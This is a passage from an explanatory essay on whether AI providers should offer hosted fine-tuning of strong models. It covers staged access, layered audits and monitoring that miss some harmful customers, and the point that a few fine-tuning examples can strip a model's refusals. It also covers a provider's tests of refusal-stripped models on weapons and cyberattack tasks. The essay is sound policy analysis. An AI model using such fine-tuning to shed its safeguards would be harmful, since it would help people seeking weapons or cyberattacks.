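A provider can grant access in stages instead of deciding everything on the first day. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes first letting a limited group only prompt the model, then widening access under monitoring. Hosted fine-tuning comes after prompting and before the weights are released, and vetted security teams and researchers can get deeper access early. A provider could treat individual customers similarly, for instance by allowing downloads only after several months of monitored use. This would delay every honest new customer, and a patient fraudster could still wait out the monitoring period.

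### Should strong models be open to fine-tuning at all?

People who favour hosted fine-tuning argue that several imperfect layers of protection can make it safe enough. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in this argument. It accepts that fine-tuning allows more misuse than prompts alone, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights, because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access. Customers still get most of the benefits of an open model.

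Layered checks help most when they miss different customers. Suppose an audit before release catches 56 of 100 harmful customers and monitoring catches half of the other 44, leaving 22 undetected. For scam letters, this would be a large improvement at a modest cost.

For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, 22 would be far too many. This is the main argument for keeping the strongest models closed to fine-tuning. Ten examples can remove a model's refusals, and then only its abilities limit what it will do. Thinking Machines itself cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Honest customers would also lose less from a ban if prompting now does most of what they used to need fine-tuning for, as OpenAI said when it announced its withdrawal. They would still lose some uses, such as adapting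 a model to a language it hardly knows, like Faroese.

Thinking Machines also thinks that some models should be held back until society has better defences. The two sides disagree about how dangerous a particular model would be without its refusals, which a provider can measure. The company measured this for its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, by fine-tuning versions to comply with harmful requests and testing them on tasks related to weapons and cyberattacks. These versions did no better than existing open models, and the company released the weights of both models.

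The most common objection to restrictions is that a determined customer can avoid every check by downloading an open model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that organisations can fine-tune such models on their own data and run them on machines they control. Refusing to fine-tune a similar model would then prevent very little misuse. The objection is especially strong for image models, since anyone with a good home computer can train an adapter on twenty photographs.

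This reply is weaker for large language models. Kimi K2 Thinking, the largest model on Tinker when the service opened to everyone, has a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of about 25 H100 chips, although compressed versions need less. The weights are public, but few fraudsters could train the model without renting a lot of hardware or using a service like Tinker. The reply also doesn't apply to a model much more capable than anything people can download, and Thinking Machines says its assessment will have to change as its models approach that level. If every developer compares its new model only with the latest open ones, each release could look like a small step while the total danger keeps growing.

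The reply applies only to customers who are trying to avoid the checks. The company with the school chatbot has no reason to download another model to escape a safety test, and neither does a business whose contractor has altered its file.
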